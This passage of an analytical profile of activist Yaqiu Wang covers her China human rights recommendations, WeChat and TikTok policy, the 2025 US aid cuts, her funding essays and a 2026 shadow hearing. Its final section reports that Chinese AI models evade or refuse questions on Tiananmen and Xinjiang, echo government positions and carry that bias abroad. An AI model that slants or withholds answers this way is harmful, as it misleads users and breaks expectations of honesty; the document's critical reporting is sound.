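- create a temporary visa for human rights defenders in danger;
- define transnational repression in law, train officials to recognize it and strengthen sanctions against those responsible;
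- punish Chinese technology companies that knowingly contribute to abuses, such as by supplying surveillance systems for use in Xinjiang;
- fund open-source tools for getting around censorship;
- hold hearings on censorship and surveillance by WeChat and other Chinese apps.

She also advised politicians who use Chinese apps to watch for manipulation of their messages and to post them elsewhere too. This advice applied to cases like that of Jenny Kwan, the Canadian legislator whose WeChat post had disappeared. Two of the seven recommendations depended directly on US government money, and four months later the government froze its foreign aid.

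### TikTok and WeChat in 2025

On January 10, 2025, the US Supreme Court heard TikTok's challenge to a law that required ByteDance to sell the app's US operations or face a ban. Days later, Wang (2025) argued in *Hong Kong issued bounties on prodemocracy activists* that Washington was neglecting WeChat. Her account of the app's hold on emigrants largely repeated her 2021 testimony to the CECC. The new evidence was thin, consisting of posts on X by an unnamed man in the United States, who complained of constant censorship, and by Vivian Wu, a Chinese journalist in New York, who described friends and relatives in China as "hostage held by CCP through Wechat."

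Wang mostly added arguments about what the government should do. She wrote that Freedom House endorsed neither the TikTok law nor a ban, because a ban would restrict the speech of millions of people and might encourage other governments to copy it. She argued that, under international human rights standards, a government should try the least restrictive measure first and move to a harsher one only if that fails. She pointed out that a US court had blocked President Trump's attempt to ban WeChat in 2020, partly on free-speech grounds.

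For WeChat, the first step would be hearings with activists, ordinary users and Tencent executives, and formal letters asking the company how it handles US users' data and posts. Wang did not say what Congress should do if Tencent refused to cooperate. She also proposed that all technology companies give approved researchers access to their data, an outside check that her 2021 plan lacked. A company could still withhold data from the researchers.

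The court upheld the TikTok law on January 17. Many TikTok users moved to RedNote, another Chinese app. RedNote began hiring censors for English-language posts, according to a Radio Free Asia report cited in the newsletter's last issue. Some of the newcomers said RedNote had removed their posts about sexual orientation. The threat of a ban on one Chinese app had sent some Americans to another with heavier censorship, which illustrates why Wang preferred rules for every platform.

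In September 2025, American and Chinese officials announced a framework agreement on TikTok's future, and Trump signed an order approving it, according to ChinaFile. The change of ownership that followed in January 2026 did not address WeChat.

### The 2025 funding cuts

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump froze US foreign aid. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told Laurie Chen of Reuters that many groups working on China had expected US-China competition to protect their funding.

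Yaqiu Wang later told members of Congress that Freedom House had lost "more than 80 percent of its programs." Freedom House gives the same figure for the programs and activities that the government's decisions ended. The figure covers programs and activities, not money or staff, although Freedom House also laid off what it called a large portion of its employees.

Several of the losses directly affected work on China. A program for religious and ethnic minorities in Asia had to close after helping about 4,000 people in three years, including displaced Uyghurs. A new project against transnational repression on five continents also had to close, less than four months after it began. The State Department canceled its grant for *Freedom on the Net* as well. Even *Freedom in the World* was affected, because Freedom House moved some of its general funds elsewhere and laid off people who had worked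 on the report part-time.

The China Dissent Monitor went offline for several months and returned on June 11, 2025, with money from individual donors. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* page lists no report between November 2024 and October 2025. Because censors delete posts quickly, researchers may never recover some of what they missed while the project was suspended. The China Media Bulletin did not return after its issue of January 31, 2025. The timing suggests the cuts ended it, but Freedom House does not mention the newsletter in its account of the affected projects.

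The freeze also stopped the organization's Emergency Assistance Program, which had helped more than 17,000 people and organizations over nearly two decades, according to a Freedom House fundraising email. Some emergency work continued, and Freedom House (2025) reported helping more than 400 human rights defenders and organizations in the past year with needs such as relocation, lawyers and medical bills.

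### The journalist in Thailand

In September 2026, Wang spoke at a shadow hearing, an unofficial hearing held by members of the minority party in Congress. In *Statement of Yaqiu Wang*, Wang (2026) described how the cuts had affected a Chinese journalist who had fled to Thailand. She and her Freedom House colleagues had helped prepare his application for resettlement in another country and guided him through each step. Then the funding ended, the program closed and "his case was stranded." She said he now faced possible deportation to China.

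She did not name the program or the man, and withholding his name is a sensible precaution for someone in his position. The story rests on her account alone, but it fits Freedom House's statement that the cuts left aid for hundreds of people, including journalists, stuck at various stages of processing. Deportation is a real danger, since Thailand forcibly returned 109 Uyghurs to China in 2015.

It is harder to judge how much the cuts changed his chances, because Wang did not say where he hoped to resettle, how far his application had progressed or whether another group had taken over his case. Even without the cuts, a government would have had to accept him. The temporary visa she had proposed to the Senate might have offered him another way out of Thailand, but US officials would have had to approve that too.

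## After Freedom House: fellowships, essays and the argument over US funding

After Freedom House, Wang held fellowships at two US universities and wrote more often for Americans about their own country. The first fellowship was at the University of Chicago's Forum for Free Inquiry and Expression, which holds events on free speech and academic freedom. The Chicago Forum (2025) called her its "Winter Fellow" in a post on December 22, and her ChinaFile biography listed the fellowship on March 3, 2026.

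By September 15, 2026, Wang was a fellow of the Penn Project on the Future of U.S.-China Relations at the University of Pennsylvania. The project chooses fellows by competition to develop recommendations for US policy toward China, and human rights is one of its subjects. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private foundation, gave the project a grant for three new groups of fellows starting in spring 2026. If Wang belongs to one of those groups, her fellowship depends on private foundation money, which she was by then urging others to seek.

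### Courage as a strategy

In May 2025, the New York Times published an essay by Wang about how Americans should respond to pressure from the Trump administration. The Minnesota Star Tribune reprinted it as *In China I learned obedience gets you nowhere* (Wang, 2025). Some advocacy groups had removed mentions of diversity from their websites and rewritten descriptions of their democracy work to suit Trump's "America First" agenda. Target, Walmart and Meta had preemptively cut back their diversity programs. Wang understood the fear but thought giving in was a mistake. She argued that open defiance is morally right and can protect people.

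She reasons that a government uses up resources and damages its reputation when it censors, intimidates or prosecutes a critic, so it may drop a target who looks likely to remain "a persistent headache." She quotes a Chinese idiom about those who "bully the weak and fear the strong." She thinks silence is less safe than it looks. Over the years, many people in China have written to her that the government had treated them unjustly and that they were too afraid to say so publicly.

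Her main example is the writer Murong Xuecun. In 2014, Beijing authorities arrested three of his friends after a small private gathering to commemorate the 1989 Tiananmen demonstrations. Murong was in Australia and believed they would otherwise have arrested him too. Two weeks later he announced in the New York Times that he was going home to turn himself in, and once in China he posted online that he was ready. Two days after that, the police summoned him for interrogation but did not arrest him. Wang guesses that he had attracted so much attention that the party thought the bad publicity would outweigh the deterrent effect of an arrest.

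Her guess is reasonable, but Murong had not been at the gathering, so the police may have cared less about him than about his friends. Wang concedes that defiance guarantees nothing. Many critics of the government have gone to prison, and Liu Xiaobo, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize, died in police custody in 2017. The private messages she received are weak evidence that silence fails, because people the government left alone had no reason to write to her. The families of jailed journalists she had described at CPJ chose to keep quiet. It is hard to check who was right, because the cases in which silence worked stay hidden.

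Yaqiu Wang also argues that defiance can restore a person's dignity, whether or not it succeeds. Wang Qiaoling, whose husband is the human rights lawyer Li Heping, endured police surveillance and evictions for speaking out about his detention, and later said she had no regrets. Yaqiu Wang returned to this theme in a Guardian essay, which the Chicago Forum shared that December. The essay's headline offered advice on finding the courage to oppose Trump, and the subheading described acting on one's convictions as risky but "profoundly good."

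Her advice is easier to follow in the United States, where critics can challenge the government in independent courts. But her American examples mainly show that defiance spreads. After Harvard resisted the administration, presidents of other universities promised to do the same, and some lawyers resigned from firms that had made deals with it. In May 2025, it was too early to know whether defiance would protect any of them.

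Wang also wrote that the Chinese authorities had monitored her activities in the United States and used internet trolls to harass her, and that the party had periodically threatened her family in China to pressure her to stop her work. She gave no dates or details, perhaps for her family's sake. Her account resembles those she had collected from other critics abroad since 2016. It does not fit her theory very well, because more than a decade of persistence had not made the authorities leave her alone. Threatening relatives takes little effort and happens out of public view, so the kind of publicity that may have saved Murong does less to prevent it.

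### The case against relying on Washington

In February 2026, Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, announced it had resumed broadcasts to China after the previous year's cuts. Many of Wang's colleagues were relieved. Wang argued in *To Ensure a More Sustainable Future*, an essay ChinaFile published on March 3, that the cuts showed the risk of depending on one funder.

The essay is about what she calls the "China human rights community," the groups, media, lawyers and activists inside and outside China who work on rights there. The US government has long been their main funder. Over two decades it paid for work on civil society, Uyghur and Tibetan rights, internet freedom and labor rights. Its reasons were partly strategic, since a world closer to American values was supposed to be more peaceful and better for American business. Wang calls the effect of the funding cuts "devastating,"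 but argues that the money already had drawbacks.

As China became a serious rival, some American politicians used its human rights record for political gain at home or to stir up nationalism. Some advocates went along with them and allied themselves with CCP critics who ignored the same rights in the United States or elsewhere. Wang finds this understandable, because getting things done requires pragmatism. But it left activists open to the charge of serving a foreign power, which the CCP uses to justify repression. It also hurt some of the people they were trying to help. Victims have told her privately that they felt "exploited," "paraded" or "misled."

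The US government's own record made the association more damaging. Wang mentions US military aid to Egypt, the alliance with Saudi Arabia after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and support for Israel during the war in Gaza. In December 2025, CIVICUS, a nonprofit that monitors civic freedoms, downgraded the United States to "obstructed," its category for countries that heavily constrain civil society. A colleague at a US-funded organization told Wang they would refuse Chinese or Saudi government money, and asked, "At what point should we also stop taking U.S. government money?"

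The victims' remarks are direct evidence of harm, though Wang does not say how many people made them. A change of funder might not end the accusations of foreign influence. China's 2017 law on foreign nongovernmental organizations covers them whether their money is public or private, and a private American foundation would still be a foreign funder. Money from Chinese people abroad would be harder to dismiss. The best argument for her proposal is practical, since a single government paid for much of the field and stopped almost overnight.

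### Who would pay instead

Later that month, in the interview *How to Be Chinese and Progressive in 2026*, Jeremy Goldkorn of ChinaFile asked her about the alternatives. She named very rich individuals, private foundations and the Chinese diaspora. She expects the very rich to give more because wealth is so concentrated, though she hesitated to call this a silver lining. They are hard to reach, but many have a family office that manages their giving. Applicants to foundations have to learn the program officers' goals.

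In her essay, Wang explains how groups might appeal to such funders. A labor rights organization could present its work in China as part of a worldwide struggle for workers' rights and seek money from foundations that support that cause. It could also argue that forced labor in China harms Western companies. Wang cites the clothing company Shein, which has reportedly kept its prices low partly by relying on government-led forced labor programs.

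Many wealthy donors have business in China, and the CCP has shut companies out of its market merely for voicing concern about human rights. Wang writes that this fear has long kept private donors away, though few admit it publicly. She wants advocates to find "creative ways" to reduce the risk and to persuade donors that the long-term benefits outweigh it, but she does not suggest any. Her 2020 proposal that foreign companies resist Beijing together had a similar gap. Everyone might gain if China respected rights, but each donor can avoid the danger by leaving the giving to someone else.

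Other donors think the problem is too big for their money to matter. Wang would point them to independent Chinese-language news outlets, which some people in China read by getting around the Great Firewall. She adds that these outlets preserve journalists' skills for the day China opens up, a future she calls "inevitable but unpredictable." The outlets' usefulness to readers now is the more persuasive reason to fund them, because a donor who doubts that China will open up has little reason to accept the other.

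Private foundations have also left this field before. According to *Funding Freedom in China*, a February 2025 opinion article in The Diplomat, the Ford Foundation ran a robust program on civil society and legal reform in China in the 1990s but later shifted away from a strong focus on rights. The Open Society Foundations reorganized its work around themes instead of concentrating on closed societies such as China. Many Chinese groups came to rely on US government aid after this private money dried up. Wang describes philanthropy as largely "uncharted" for the community, but part of the problem is that earlier funders withdrew, and new ones could too.

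The article is more encouraging about cost, saying that as little as $5 million from a handful of donors would "do much to sustain this work". It gives Ford's budget for China as $12 million a year. Neither the article nor Wang's essay says how much Washington had been spending in total, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap $5 million would fill.

Wang places her greatest hope in the diaspora. She described her ideal donor to Goldkorn as someone with a first degree from China and a doctorate from the United States who works at Google and whose wife works at Facebook. She has friends like this, some of whom had family locked down in Shanghai for months during the pandemic. They dislike Xi but have no interest in competition between great powers. They also dislike the existing human rights community, she said, so "we need to build a new one" that keeps human rights separate from national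 security.

She expects an organization with such donors to provide more services and write fewer reports, and perhaps to lean more openly to the left or right. Staff would also recruit supporters as they raised money, because they would have to explain their work to people with a personal stake in it. But if these groups write fewer reports, someone else will have to fund much of the monitoring of disappearances and harassment that the cuts reduced.

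Fear is a problem here too. Wang's friends worry that the Chinese government would learn of a donation and harass them when they visit China. Activists may suspect that a generous stranger is an agent trying to map their network. The conviction of Wang Shujun, the false dissident in New York, had shown that they have reason to be careful. Anonymous giving would ease the donors' fear but make activists more suspicious. Yaqiu Wang recognizes both fears but doesn't say how to overcome them. Her evidence that the diaspora would give comes mainly from people she knows, and she says nobody has tried the idea systematically. A small trial would be more informative than further argument.

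*Chinese Activists Are in Shock over Cuts to U.S. Human Rights Programs*, published by ChinaFile in May 2025, argues for restoring US funding. According to the article, foundations should rescue some of the groups that lost grants, but no private funder is large enough to replace the US government. It calls on China scholars to press Congress to restore money for the State Department's human rights bureau, two broadcasters and the National Endowment for Democracy, which makes grants to activists. One of the broadcasters is Voice of America, and Wang learned English from its programs. Universities could also help by offering displaced activists visas, lectures or paid work.

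One activist quoted in the article said the US government had "betrayed" her community. Her reaction supports both sides of the argument, since it shows how much the money mattered and how dangerous it was to depend on it. The two proposals also differ in timing, since Congress could restore a grant program in its next budget, while a network of diaspora donors would take years to build.

### The shadow hearing

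Six months after her essay, Wang asked Congress at a shadow hearing to use its spending power for human rights work on China. The hearing, held on September 15, 2026, was about Trump's planned meeting with Xi at the White House. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), it was convened by Ro Khanna, the committee's senior minority member, and Jim McGovern, his counterpart on the CECC.

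In her statement, Wang warned that Washington had pulled back while repression continued. Eight members of Zion Church in Beijing were still in custody after a nationwide crackdown the previous October. In July, authorities in Tibet had arrested the activist Zhang Yi, who had shown someone a photograph of the Dalai Lama. China had also detained Min Zin, a US citizen who studies Burma, on espionage charges that Wang called "bogus." He had traveled to China because a Chinese institution had invited him.

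She said Congress could hold oversight hearings on the canceled grants and their effects, fund democracy and human rights programs related to China, and give sustained diplomatic attention to censorship, religious and ethnic persecution, and transnational repression. These proposals were much less detailed than the list she had given the Senate in 2024. She did not say how much money she wanted or which programs should come first. She also did not propose a way to stop an administration from freezing the money again, although her March essay had described some of the 2025 cuts as unlawful. The members who convened the hearing were in the minority and could not pass any of this on their own.

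Her request seems to contradict the March essay, and she did not address this in her statement. The two are compatible if she objects to dependence on US money rather than to every grant. In the essay, she advises human rights groups on how to survive in the long run, but does not tell them to refuse government money in the meantime. In the statement, she addresses what Congress should do now for people who cannot wait for new donors, such as the journalist stranded in Thailand. Private donors also cannot conduct diplomacy, so the US government would have a role even if it provided no funding. Her 2021 request that the US government invest in Chinese-language journalism also fits this reading.

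Her concern about Washington's record is harder to reconcile with a request for more funding, because if a US grant damages a group's credibility, a new one would too. In September, she again said that US conduct at home, including immigration raids and pressure on universities and news organizations, was weakening the country's position abroad, but she presented this as reversible. She told the members that her criticism came from "gratitude, not cynicism," because the United States had supported the Chinese people's struggle for freedom and given her the freedom to speak. On this view, groups should find other funders, and the US government should also become a better funder.

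### Censorship inside AI models

According to Goldkorn's introduction to the March 2026 interview, he and Wang also discussed how the internet and AI are challenging ideas of free speech. The published excerpt covers only funding, but Wang explained her views on Chinese AI in a China Brief article that same month. Her 2020 Politico essay had mentioned AI as a tool for censors. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) discusses censorship that is built into AI models and exported with them.

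China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to "adhere to core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites subversion or damages the national image. Wang explains that developers therefore have to keep politically sensitive material out of their training data and filter their models' answers. She cites tests in which leading Chinese models refused or evaded questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang, or repeated the government's position.

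These models are spreading because they are cheap and many are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and adapt them. They can also run on data centers and telecommunications networks that Chinese companies build abroad. Wang reports that Chinese models accounted for over half of global use in February 2026, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). That figure does not measure how often people ask the models about politics.

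Her best evidence that the controls persist when Chinese models are used abroad comes from the China Media Project. It found that some foreign companies using a DeepSeek model had tried to remove the model's pro-CCP bias, sometimes without success, while others had not tried. It also examined a Ugandan chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen-3 model. The chatbot repeated Beijing's views on China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. The softened criticism is harder to attribute to Beijing, since the local developers' changes could also have caused it.

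Wang could have distinguished more clearly between control through filters and control through training. Developers who download a model can avoid filters that run on the Chinese company's servers, but they still get any bias from training. Her prediction of a global information environment "heavily shaped by Beijing" also goes beyond what the tests showed, since they measured models' answers and not whether users believed them.

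The rest of the article discusses China's proposed international rules for AI. Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for respecting each country's sovereignty and laws. A 13-point plan from 2025 mentions privacy and data security but not freedom of expression or access to information. Wang argues that wide adoption of this approach would make it harder to challenge governments that use AI against their own citizens. She sees the same emphasis on state authority in China's positions on internet governance and at the United Nations.

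She also accuses Beijing of ignoring its own principles. It has signed statements supporting linguistic and cultural diversity in AI, but according to an Australian Strategic Policy Institute report she cites, it uses language models in minority languages to deepen surveillance of ethnic minorities. Her other evidence, that China stayed out of several international agreements on AI, is weaker, since she notes that the United States also declined to join one of them, a declaration on military AI in early 2026.
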